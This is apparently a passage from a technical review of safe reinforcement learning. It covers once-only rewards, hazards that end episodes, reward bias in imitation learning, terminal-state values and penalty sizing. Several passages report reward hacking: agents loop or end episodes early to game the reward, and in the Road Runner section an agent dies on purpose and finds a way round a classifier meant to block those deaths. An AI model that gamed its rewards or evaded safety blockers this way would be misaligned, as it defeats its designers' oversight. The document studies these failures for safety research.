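However, the proof relies on rewards that depend on groups of places. Collecting as many plain tokens as possible on a limited route is an easier problem, the ordinary *orienteering problem*. It is still hard to solve exactly, but *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) cites fast algorithms that guarantee nearly half of the best value on any graph whose edges can be travelled in both directions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the problem of collecting once-only tokens on a grid can't be approximated.

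### The SubPO algorithm

Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, *submodular policy optimisation* (SubPO), adjusts the policy directly. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states, the actions and the value of F after each step.
2. Calculate the marginal gain of each new state, given the states visited before it in that episode.
3. Credit each action with the sum of the gains from that step to the end of the episode, minus a baseline that may depend on the past.
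4. Change the policy's parameters θ to make actions with high credit more likely.

In symbols, the gradient for the last step is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ ∇log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) × ( Σ_{j≥i} gain_{j+1} − bᵢ ) ]

where J is the expected value of F, π_θ is the policy and bᵢ is the baseline. The gains of an episode add up to F minus the value of the starting state, by the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

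Suppose an agent visits token A, an empty cell, token A again and then token B. The gains are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the action that led back to A gets credit only for the later visit to B. If each visit to A counted in full, that action would get credit for 2 and the agent would learn to go back. On a grid where tokens disappear once collected, these gains are already the environment's ordinary rewards. SubPO is then effectively a standard policy-gradient method, and its additions matter mainly for more complicated rewards such as camera coverage.

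The guarantees for SubPO do not help with tokens either. One depends on the *curvature* c, the largest share of its value that a state can lose because of earlier visits. A table-based version of SubPO reaches at least 1 − c of the best value, so it reaches at least 60% if no state ever loses more than 40% of its value. A token loses all of its value after the first visit, so c = 1 and the guarantee is zero. Another result guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but it assumes that the agent can jump from any state to almost any other in one move.

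### Experiments with and without memory

The discrete experiments used grids of 30 by 30 cells and episodes of 40 steps. Prajapat and colleagues generated ten environments for each task and trained 20 times in each, with 500 episodes per update. They compared three agents. SubPO-M's policy takes only the current state as input, SubPO-NM's takes the history, and ModPO, the baseline, receives the full value of a state at every visit.

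In the item-collection task, the agent had to gather a set number of items from each of four groups of fruit, and items beyond that number earned nothing. With probability 0.1, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one. This implies that at least one move goes wrong in about 96% of episodes, so a fixed plan that depends only on the time step would rarely be enough. SubPO-NM performed best, as one would expect, but SubPO-M came close.

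The difference was larger in a building with two rooms joined by a corridor. The agent started in the middle of the corridor and had just enough time to cover both rooms. SubPO-M explored mainly one room, while SubPO-NM learned to continue to the other. Moves always succeeded in this task, so a policy with a clock could have covered both rooms, but SubPO-M did not learn one. Memory can therefore make a good policy easier to learn even when the agent could in principle do without memory.

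ModPO tended to get stuck where the reward was high. In a task based on gorilla nests, it kept returning to an area with many nests. In a simulated racing task that rewarded the car for the stretch of track it could see, the car stayed near the start. This is the same loop around a repeatable reward, and it was expected because ModPO learned from a reward that counted repeated visits, while its score counted each place once. The comparison shows what happens when the designer leaves the history out of the reward, but it does not show that standard algorithms fail on tokens that disappear.

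Submodular rewards in this theory never fall as the agent visits more states, so they can't represent a penalty for a hazard. Prajapat and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty to keep the racing car off the walls.

### Two later methods

*Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) replaces the difficult problem with a series of ordinary ones. The method starts with any route and gives each combination of place and time a fixed reward. The sum of these rewards equals F on the current route and does not exceed F on any other. An ordinary planning algorithm finds the best route for these rewards, and the method then computes new rewards from that route and repeats. If moves always succeed, the route never gets worse from one round to the next.

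A token on the current route is worth +1 when the agent first reaches it and 0 at every other time. A token off the route is worth +1 at only one chosen time. The planner therefore cannot count a token twice, but it may miss a route that reaches the token a step too early or too late.

The main improvement is that the method also handles rewards for states that are worth more together, and rewards that combine both patterns. Its guarantee for submodular rewards still depends on curvature, so it also provides no useful bound for tokens. In tests on a grid of 400 states, it chose measurement points about as well as SubPO, and performed close to the best possible policy. But it requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, so it plans rather than learning by trial and error.

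In one test, the agent earned reward for covering new ground, plus a bonus C if its whole route avoided a known set of unsafe places. De Santi and colleagues report that their method clearly beat a planner that ignored interactions between states. The bonus is a once-only reward, which the agent loses at its first unsafe step. Later unsafe steps carry no further penalty, so the agent no longer has an incentive to avoid them.

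*Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (Anand, Banerjee and Ali, 2025) changes the data from which SubPO learns. After each episode, the method compares the visited states in pairs to find those that add little to others. In each pruning round, it keeps a random sample and drops about 65% of the rest, starting with the most redundant. With the paper's settings, about 160 states would remain from a 700-step episode.

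| Task | SubPO | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, each place counts once | 119.3 | 129.8 |
| Graph, repeated visits count | 54.5 | 77.4 |
| Simulated four-legged robot, area covered | 2,612 | 2,636 |

For once-only rewards, the gains are about 9% on the graph and 1% for the robot. The graph scores are averages over 100 runs, reported without a measure of spread. Anand and colleagues also report steadier training. They do not report how long training took, and comparing all pairs of states takes a lot of computation, so they show an improvement in reward but not in speed.

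### New cells and unknown hazards

Once an agent has taken the nearest token, it must go somewhere else to earn more, which changes the kind of risk it faces. Suppose 3% of cells hide a hazard that never moves. If an agent circles between two cells, there is a 6% chance that at least one of them is hazardous, however long it circles. An agent that visits 40 new cells has a 70% chance of meeting a hazard. The circling agent is repeatedly exposed to dangers it could know about, such as the lava cell beside a repeatable token, while the collecting agent keeps entering cells it knows nothing about. Methods that explore only from a known safe region directly address the risk of entering unknown cells.

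If tokens return to the same cells in every episode, the agent gradually learns the layout, and most of the harm happens early in training. If the tokens move, the agent has a reason to keep entering new cells until much later in training.

An agent can also decide that the next token isn't worth the trip. Suppose the next token is worth +1 and lies four steps away, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode. A safe exit worth B is available from any cell, and there is no discounting. The agent survives the four steps with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 and can then take both the token and the exit. Going on pays if

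0.95⁴ × (1 + B) > B, or B < 0.8145 / 0.1855 ≈ 4.4

The agent risks losing the exit, so a more valuable exit makes it more cautious. The limit also depends strongly on the distance:

| Steps to the next token | Going on pays if B is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 2.0 |

The limit of 4.4 applies if nothing else lies beyond the token. If a second token lies one step further on, the limit rises to about 7.0. Discounting with γ = 0.95 lowers the limit for a single token four steps away to 2.0, because delay and danger each multiply the value of future reward by 0.95 at every step.

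An agent that can collect the same token repeatedly may never take the exit. If it can collect +1 every two steps and the exit is worth less than 9.3, continuing is always better, so every episode without a time limit ends at the hazard. If each token can be collected only once, the agent is led into unknown cells to collect more, but eventually the nearest remaining token is too far away to be worth collecting, and the agent takes the exit.

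To know when to stop collecting, the agent must remember which tokens it has taken. Suppose the exit is worth 10, the agent has already taken the nearby token, and the next one is four steps away. The agent should leave. If it forgot taking the nearby token, it would continue, because a token one step away is worth the risk whenever the exit is worth less than 19. The agent must also know the risk. If the true chance of the episode ending is 10% per step, a token four steps away is worth the risk only when the exit is worth less than 1.9.

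### Collecting prizes on a dangerous route

Researchers who plan routes for robot teams study the same trade-off as a version of the orienteering problem. Jorgensen and colleagues consider robots that deliver aid in a war zone. Each site counts once, even if several robots reach it, and the probability that a robot survives each road is known. The planner maximises the expected number of sites visited while keeping each robot's probability of returning at or above a given minimum.

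In their small example, there are five sites, including the starting point, and each robot must have at least a 0.75 probability of returning. One robot visits 3.88 sites on average and returns with probability 0.794. Adding a second robot on another route raises the average to 4.905 sites, but it also raises the expected number of lost robots from 0.21 to as much as 0.46, since the second robot has up to a 0.25 probability of being lost. A third robot could add at most 0.095 sites to the average.

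The return requirement also makes planning easier. Survival probabilities multiply along a route, so their logarithms add, and the planner can treat risk like a limited supply of fuel. At a 5% risk per step, a requirement of 0.75 allows a route of at most five steps. If every permitted route is fairly safe, the planner loses little by ignoring the chance that a robot fails before reaching a particular site. Jorgensen and colleagues use this to plan one robot's route at a time, with a guarantee on the result.

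Simon, Richley and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment*, look for plans in which neither the expected reward nor the expected number of surviving robots can improve without making the other worse. A person then chooses among these plans, with no fixed requirement for the probability of return. In their example, three robots enter an art museum to photograph the galleries. The probability of surviving a passage ranges from 0.8 on the staircase to 0.97 in the safest part of the first floor.

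Their search found 167 such plans. In the most cautious one they describe, a single robot photographs the most valuable galleries on one side of the first floor. In the most daring, all three robots go in and their routes overlap, so another robot can still reach a gallery if the first is lost. A trip upstairs and back crosses the staircase twice, and those crossings alone leave a robot with at most a 0.64 chance of returning.

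The order of visits also matters. Suppose a robot can visit two equally valuable rooms in either order, one behind a passage with survival probability 0.97 and the other behind a passage with survival probability 0.8. Visiting the safer room first gives 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.8 ≈ 1.75 rooms on average, while the other order gives 1.58, even though the chance of surviving both passages is the same.

In the museum, a lost robot's earlier photographs still count because it has already sent them. Simon and colleagues mention a foraging problem in which a robot that fails to return loses everything it has collected. In the stopping example, this rule would add the tokens already taken to the value of the exit. If tokens are always four steps apart and the exit itself is worth nothing, the agent should leave after collecting five tokens, because five is the first whole number above 4.4.

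These planners are given the survival probabilities, which a learning agent has to discover. Simon and colleagues suggest starting with a rough estimate for each passage and updating it whenever a robot survives or is lost. The robots would then have to balance collecting rewards against testing passages that might be safer, and some of what they learned would come from losing robots.

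## How does behaviour change when a hazard ends the episode?

A hazard that ends the episode deters a learning agent because the agent can no longer collect later rewards, just as a robot lost in a museum can take no more photographs. The more those rewards are worth, the more the hazard deters the agent.

Suppose an agent stands next to a strip of lava. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, there is no discounting, and reaching the goal ends the episode. The direct route crosses three lava cells and is ten steps shorter than the safe route. If the lava is a recurring hazard with a penalty of c per cell, the direct route avoids 10 × 0.1 = 1 in step penalties but adds 3c in lava penalties, so the agent crosses the lava unless c is above about 0.33.

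If the first contact with lava ends the episode, the direct route no longer leads to the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of +10, each step gives −0.1, and the safe route takes 20 steps. Going around the lava gives 10 − 2 = 8, while stepping into it gives −0.1 − c, where c is the lava penalty. The agent therefore avoids the lava even at c = 0.

If the goal is worth only +1 and the safe route takes 40 steps, going around gives 1 − 4 = −3. The agent then does better to step into the lava at once, unless c is above 2.9. Waiting doesn't help, because each step spent waiting also adds a 0.1 penalty.

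| Goal and safe route | Return from the safe route | Penalty per cell that deters, recurring lava | Penalty that deters, terminating lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10, 20 steps | 8 | above 0.33 | none needed |
| +1, 40 steps | −3 | above 0.33 | above 2.9 |

If the agent can enter lava repeatedly without ending the episode, the penalty needed to keep it out depends only on how much the shortcut saves, but if lava ends the episode, the penalty needed depends on everything that would have happened afterwards, including parts of the task unrelated to lava.

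### Survival bias and termination bias

The same arithmetic applies to a goal that ends the episode. Suppose the designer adds 0.2 to the reward for every step, changing it from −0.1 to +0.1. If every episode lasted exactly 100 steps, this would add 20 to the return of every policy and leave their ranking unchanged. But an agent that ends the episode early receives only part of that 20. With the goal worth +1, its best policy is now to avoid both the lava and the goal until time has almost run out.

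An agent that earns reward by staying in an episode tends to prolong it (*survival bias*), and one that loses reward by staying tends to end it early (*termination bias*). *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) studies both biases in agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations. These agents are trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. The agent earns more reward for steps that look more like the expert's.

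Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both increase with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order. However, each additional step in the episode raises the total reward under the first formula and lowers it under the second.

Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other. Just before the last step, the agent can finish and receive R. It can also alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever, which gives

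γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

The return from looping is at least R, the return from finishing, when γ is about 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99, looping returns about 50 times as much as finishing.

Jena and colleagues propose a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. If a wrong action gives −R and a right one gives +R, the loop is worth −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse than following the expert to the end. This reasoning requires the discriminator to identify a right action in every state. In states the expert never visited, a real discriminator may classify every action as wrong, which would again give the agent a reason to end the episode.

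They tested the three formulas on five grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection, with 1,000 demonstrations for each. In Empty and DoorKey, only the goal or the time limit ends an episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, reaching either the lava or the goal ends the episode. Each entry in the table is the share of 60 test episodes that succeeded.

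| Reward per step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative: log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative and constant: log 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With positive rewards, the agents almost never finished, and their episodes ran to the time limit. This is strong evidence for survival bias.

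The constant negative reward contains no information about the task, yet agents trained with it solved Empty every time and reached the goal in 65% of the DistShift episodes. An agent can therefore appear to have learned from the expert when it has only learned to end the episode. In GoToDoor, an agent that opened the nearest door would be right about a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues give 0.25 for this case in their text but 0.38 in their table.

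The evidence for termination bias is weaker when the agent has a trained discriminator. Jena and colleagues write that the negative reward fails when an episode can end in several ways, but agents trained with it still succeeded in 83% to 93% of episodes. Success rates were 4 to 12 percentage points higher with the neutral reward, which is a small difference for a sample of 60 episodes from three training runs.

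### A test with three states

Small differences between programs can decide which bias an agent has. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tests to detect the bias. The agent starts in one of two states and can move back and forth between them for up to ten steps. From the second state, it can also move to a third, which ends the episode. Every state gives +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay as long as possible, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave at the first opportunity.

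Freire and colleagues trained three published implementations of GAIL on demonstrations from the best policy, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched that policy in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. All three had demonstrations of the right behaviour in both tests, so an implementation that passed only one probably did so because its bias happened to suit the task.

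Another method tested learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. Its performance ranged from expert level to random. The implementation compared stretches of equal length, which all earn the same reward in these tests, so the comparisons provided no training signal and the agent kept its initial, random reward function.

### What is the state after the ending worth?

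Both biases arise from how the learning update handles the end of an episode. There is no next state to value, so most software uses 0 in place of that value. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, points out that this 0 can favour or discourage ending the episode, depending on the rewards. It is better than anything the agent could get by continuing if all rewards are negative, and worse if they are all positive.

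Kobayashi demonstrated the effect in ordinary reinforcement learning, without an expert. In one task, the agent balances a double pendulum, and the episode ends when the pendulum falls. The original reward is positive and at most 10 per step. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from each reward so that none was positive, then trained agents for 2,000 episodes with 12 random seeds. In the PyBullet simulator, the average score of an algorithm based on PPO fell from 8,341 to 140. At 10 points per step, that is a drop from more than 800 steps to about 14. The average score of an algorithm based on soft actor-critic fell from 7,458 to 140.

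If the episode had never ended, subtracting 10 from the reward at each step would not have changed which policy was best, because at γ = 0.99 it would have lowered the value of every policy by 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. But a fall ended the episode, and the value after it stayed at 0, so falling became up to 1,000 points more attractive compared with balancing.

The usual remedy is to give the ending an explicit value by treating it as an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward r_a at every step. Its value is r_a/(1 − γ). In the example with the distant goal, suppose γ = 0.99 and r_a = −0.1, the same as for an ordinary step. The agent then receives −0.1 per step forever whether it enters the lava, reaches the goal or keeps walking, for a discounted total of −10 in each case. Only reaching the goal adds to this total, by 0.99³⁹ × 1 ≈ 0.68, so the agent walks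 the 40 steps to the goal even though the lava carries no penalty of its own.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an imitation method by Kostrikov and colleagues, learns the absorbing-state reward r_a from the demonstrations. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of it on the MiniGrid tasks. It solved Empty every time and DoorKey in 83% of episodes, but scored 0.26 in GoToDoor, 0.70 in RedBlueDoors and 0.76 in DistShift. They attribute the low scores to the method's use of the same absorbing state for all endings. If much of the return comes from that state, reaching a wrong door earns almost as much as reaching the right one. Separate absorbing states would avoid this, but the designer would have to know which endings are failures.

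Kobayashi's solution is to deliberately assign a low value to what follows the end of an episode. The method estimates the final state's value as if the episode had continued, then subtracts a correction that is smaller when the system has almost settled. With the negative pendulum reward in PyBullet, this raised the average score from 140 to 6,630 for the PPO-based algorithm and to 9,125 for the other. With the original positive reward, the PPO-based algorithm's score fell from 8,341 to 5,976, though scores varied greatly between runs. A low value also discourages successful endings, so the agent may keep exploring after it has found a good solution.

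Termination bias also appeared on a physical robot. Kobayashi trained a chain of five motorised joints, hanging from a bar, to swing in time. The reward was always negative, and the episode ended in failure when a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the terminal state had the usual value of 0, the robot learned to reach this limit as fast as possible. It learned to swing only with the method that set this value deliberately low. Each method had three training runs.

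### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent can benefit from dying. The player collects birdseed while running from a coyote, and loses a life if caught. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "score exploit" in which agents learn to die at a particular moment on Level 1, which sends them back to repeat part of that level. They earn more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

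The agent can fairly be said to die on purpose, in the sense that its learned policy leads it to the coyote because this increases the score. One agent trained by Saunders and colleagues provides strong evidence of this. They had added a classifier to block moves that would lead to a death on Level 1. After about 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die that the classifier missed, by running along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote.

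Dying lets the agent collect the same rewards again. The death resembles a hazard that ends the episode and is followed by a restart, except that rewards after the restart still count towards the same return. If training ended the episode at each lost life, the replayed points would not count towards the return, and this incentive would disappear. The exploit also depends on the agent being bad at Level 2. Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum, since a player who had mastered both levels would have no use for it.

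### Once-only and repeatable rewards change the stakes

A terminating hazard deters an agent more when more reward is left to collect. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.2 per step from repeatable tokens and has 30 steps left. If it crashes now, it loses an average of 6 in future reward. If all that remains is two non-repeatable tokens worth 1 each, it loses at most 2.

This difference can decide whether the agent takes a risk. Suppose a move earns an extra 0.3 but then has a 10% chance of ending the episode. With repeatable tokens, the expected loss is 0.6, so the agent declines, but with two once-only tokens the expected loss is at most 0.2, so it accepts.

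The agent becomes less cautious as time runs out if tokens are repeatable, and as it collects them if each can be taken only once. With repeatable tokens and ten steps left, a crash forfeits only 2 in reward. With once-only tokens, a crash after the last one forfeits nothing, however much time remains. If each step also carries a penalty of 0.1 and there is no exit, entering the lava is then the best way to stop the penalties, and an agent that had avoided it all episode will walk into it. A designer can prevent this by ending the episode when the last token is gone or by adding an exit.

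An agent that is more cautious at each step can still crash in more episodes if it keeps going for longer. For example, an agent with repeatable tokens that faces a 1% risk per step for 30 steps would crash in 26% of episodes. An agent with once-only tokens that faces a 2% risk per step but leaves after ten steps would crash in 18%.

These figures are all calculations. Jena et al. and Kobayashi varied the sign of the reward or the value of the ending, but they did not compare one-time rewards with repeatable ones, so their experiments don't test this interaction.

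### Discounting as a risk of ending

Some environments have a risk that is the same whatever the agent does, such as a battery that may fail at any moment. If the episode continues with probability γ after each step, the agent is still there to collect a reward t steps away with probability γᵗ. The expected sum of undiscounted rewards is therefore the ordinary discounted return, whatever the policy. For example, discounting with γ = 0.99 is equivalent to not discounting and having a 1% chance of the episode ending at each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses this equivalence.

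If the agent also discounts future rewards, its effective discount factor is γ times the probability of surviving each step. With γ = 0.99 and a 2% risk of termination per step, this is 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97. A reward 50 steps away is then worth 22% of its undiscounted value, compared with 61% without the risk.

Unavoidable danger can make an agent less careful about avoidable danger. At γ = 0.99, an endless reward of 0.2 per step is worth 0.2/0.01 = 20, but only about 6.7 if each step also carries an unavoidable 2% risk of ending the episode. Stepping into lava then loses the agent only a third as much, so it will accept larger risks near the lava. Lowering the discount factor has the same effect in an environment without the unavoidable risk.

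A lower discount factor can represent only a risk that is constant and known. Lava endangers the agent only if it makes certain moves, so discounting every reward more heavily does not teach it where the lava is. If the risk is constant within an episode but unknown, the right discount is no longer exponential. Fedus and colleagues consider risks drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of surviving t steps is then 1/(1 + kt), and discounting rewards by this chance is called *hyperbolic discounting*. For k = 0.05, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 17%, compared with 0.7% for a known risk equal to k. An agent that has survived for a long time is probably in one of the safer episodes, so it should discount the distant future less steeply.

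One test used a simple environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i has length i² and ends with a reward of i. Hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single discount factor tested. But an agent using a discount factor of 0.975 still chose the best path, so the better estimates didn't lead to a better decision in this test.

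A hazard can also raise the risk of ending without ending the episode at once. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) model a passenger or operator who tolerates some bad behaviour but eventually stops the agent. Each action has a cost that the agent cannot see. At every step, the episode ends with probability

1 / (1 + exp(b − total cost so far))

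where b is a measure of the observer's patience. Take b = 5 and a cost of 1 for each contact with a hazard. The chance of ending at a given step is 0.7% before any contact, 1.8% after one, 27% after four and 50% after five. The first contact seems almost harmless, but it raises the risk for the rest of the episode. The chance of lasting another 50 steps falls from 71% to 40%.

The agent has to infer the costs from when its episodes end. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that it can also learn from each step at which the observer does not intervene. Their algorithm adds the estimated total cost to the state and uses the estimated risk as a discount factor that changes from step to step. It also trains several networks to estimate the cost and uses the lowest estimate. This encourages the agent to try actions with uncertain costs, and probably leads to more interventions early in training than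 a cautious estimate would.

### Ending the episode as a safety method

A designer can also end episodes deliberately, to turn a limit on harm into an ordinary learning problem. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, start from a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost at or below a budget C. They convert it in three steps:

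1. Add the total cost so far to the state.
2. While this total is at most C, leave the rewards and the transitions as they are.
3. As soon as it exceeds C, move the agent to an absorbing state and give it a final reward r_e.

Ending the episode when the agent exceeds its budget of hazard contacts produces an *early-terminated MDP*. This has no separate constraint, so any standard algorithm can work on it. If the budget is zero, the first contact ends the episode and the agent doesn't need to keep track of the total.

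Proposition 1 of the paper is that, if r_e is low enough, the best policy in the new problem is also the best policy in the original one. In the proof, a policy that stays within the budget never triggers the ending, so it earns the same in both problems. A policy that exceeds the budget earns its rewards up to that point plus r_e, and a sufficiently negative r_e makes this total lower than the best safe policy's. In the opening example, the distant goal is a case with C = 0. The safe route is worth −3 and the lava is worth −0.1 + r_e, so r_e must be below −2.9.

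The proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that at least one policy stays within the budget. If outcomes are random, the two problems can differ. A constraint on the *expected* cost allows some episodes to exceed the budget as long as the average stays within it, but early termination cuts off every episode that goes over.

#### The gain in learning speed

Sun and colleagues also argue that early termination makes learning faster, because the agent does not have to learn what to do after a violation. They measure this by *regret*, the total reward that an agent loses during training compared with the best policy. If |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones, the ratio between the worst-case regret of any algorithm on the original problem and that of a good algorithm on the early-terminated one is at least

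|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

On a grid with 100 states, this ratio is 1.04 with 5 lava cells, 1.64 with 40 and 9.1 with 90. The guaranteed advantage is therefore small unless most of the grid is dangerous. The result also requires that an agent cannot return to permitted states after entering a forbidden one. The ratio compares worst cases, so it does not predict the advantage on any particular grid. The bound for the original problem comes from a task whose constraint rules out no policy.

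Regret measures lost reward, not harm. Early termination with C = 0 ends the episode at the first contact with a hazard, but more episodes then fit into the same number of training steps. If an agent has a 5% chance of touching lava at each step, its episodes last 20 steps on average, and 100,000 training steps include about 5,000 contacts. Without early termination, the same chance per step would also lead to about 5,000 contacts. Early termination reduces contacts if the agent would otherwise have stayed in the lava for several steps, or if it makes the agent learn faster.

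#### The experiments

In the main maze test, the agent started in the middle of a 16 by 16 area with lava and had 32 steps to find a target at the edge. Sun and colleagues added a short memory to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous movement, and combined it with early termination. They compared this combination with plain TD3 and two methods designed for cost limits, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of PPO. They ran each method ten times.

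| Method | Successful runs, easy maze | Successful runs, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |
| Early termination and TD3 with memory | 10 | 8 |

The difference is large, but the table does not show how much early termination contributed, because the best-performing method differs from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in its basic algorithm and its memory as well as in how it treats lava.

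Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of ending the episode more clearly in a test with simulated walking robots. They trained TD3, with and without the memory, on three robots that had to move forward without falling. Both versions learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode. However, falling already prevents these robots from moving fast, so the best policy would avoid it even without a constraint. The result shows that early termination can speed up learning, but not that it resolves a conflict between reward and safety.

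They also applied the method to tasks that allow some cost, including Safety Gym's Goal task with budgets of 25 for a point robot and 50 for a car. Instead of letting the agent continue after reaching a hazard, they ended the episode at the first unit of cost, as if the budget were zero. Their agents achieved high reward at low cost. For the car, ending the episode early worked better than giving the agent its remaining budget and time as extra inputs, even though the stricter rule forbids some behaviour the task allows.

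#### The agent sees fewer states

Ending the episode at the first contact also prevents the agent from seeing what lies beyond the hazard. Suppose the way out of the starting area takes ten steps, and a randomly moving agent has a 20% chance of touching lava at each step. Only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of its episodes get past these ten steps, and about 1% get past twenty. With a recurring hazard, the agent would receive the penalties and continue, so it would learn about the area on the other side.

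Sun and colleagues call this *limited state visitation*, and they added the memory to address it. A small recurrent network summarises the last few states, actions and rewards and passes the summary to the rest of the agent. In the maze, the agent needs only its current position to make a decision, so they attribute the benefit of memory to better generalisation to unfamiliar states. When every episode began at the centre of the maze, the version with memory learned much better than plain TD3. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, since the added network changes the agent in other ways too. If the designer can choose where episodes begin, starting at random places is a more direct way to show the agent more of the maze.

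Neither remedy helps if every route to the goal crosses the hazard. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent enclosed by a ring of lava, with a budget that allows one crossing. If the first contact ends the episode, the agent can never leave the ring or learn about the area outside. It needs the full construction, which counts the cost and ends the episode only when the agent exceeds the budget.

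## How large must a penalty be?

A designer who ends the episode at a hazard must still choose how large the penalty should be. The early-termination proof by Sun and colleagues, for example, requires only that the final reward be "low enough". The hazard remains worth entering if the penalty is too small, while too large a penalty makes the agent learn slowly or give up on the task.

Suppose an agent can take a careful route to a goal, take a shortcut, or wait at the start and earn 0. Excluding the lava penalty, the careful route earns 8 on average and the shortcut earns 9. The careful route ends in lava in 5% of episodes, and the shortcut does in 10%.

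| Lava penalty | Careful route | Shortcut | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 7.5 | 8 | 0 | Shortcut |
| −50 | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | Careful route |
| −200 | −2 | −11 | 0 | Waiting |

The careful route gives up 1 in reward and lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, so the agent prefers it to the shortcut only if the penalty is larger than 1/0.05 = 20. If the penalty exceeds 8/0.05 = 160, the agent does better by waiting.

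Sometimes no penalty for falling in lava will make the agent take the careful route. If the shortcut ended in lava in 5.5% of episodes, the penalty would have to exceed 1/0.005 = 200 to make the careful route better than the shortcut. But at a penalty of about 164, the agent would already switch from the shortcut to waiting. The designer would have to change something else, such as by adding a penalty for each step spent waiting.

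A large penalty can also slow learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose a move along the edge of the lava has a 2% chance of slipping in, the lava penalty is −100 and the learning rate is 0.1. On average, the penalty lowers the value of the move by 2, but a single slip lowers the agent's estimate in the Q-table by about 10. The agent must repeat the move about 22 times without slipping to recover 90% of that drop, and it rarely tries the move because the estimate is now so low. The SafeLife agents that achieved almost nothing at a side-effect penalty of 1.5 may have had either problem.

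### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe whatever rewards the task gives. They consider tasks without discounting in which hazards end the episode. They define a *safe policy* as one that has the lowest possible probability of ending in a hazard from every state. This standard is strict because it requires the policy to give up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk.

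The analysis covers only policies that are certain to end the episode. It assumes that an agent's total reward falls without limit if the episode never ends, which rules out waiting forever. Safety Gym, however, has no penalty for time, so a robot can stand still until the 1,000-step limit and earn 0.

Their formula depends on two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all the policies they count. The *controllability* C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety:

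C = min over π₁ ≠ π₂ of max over s of | P(safe ending from s under π₁) − P(safe ending from s under π₂) |

For each pair of different policies, this takes the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. If R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task, the *Minmax penalty* is

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C }

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate it with a chain of four states, in which s1 is a hazard and s3 is the goal.

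```
s1 ← s0 → s2 → s3
```

Every move gives a reward of −1, and the agent receives 0 once the episode is over. When moves always succeed, the agent at s0 can walk to the goal for a return of −2 or step into the hazard for −1. Without an extra penalty, it chooses the hazard, a case of termination bias. The longest route takes two steps, so D = 2. One choice always ends safely and the other never does, so C = 1. With R_min = −1 and R_max = 0, the formula gives (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2. This is the exact threshold, since the agent prefers the goal when the hazard gives less than −2.

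Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the best policy is safe for all task rewards if the reward at hazards is below the Minmax penalty, and unsafe for all task rewards if it is above.

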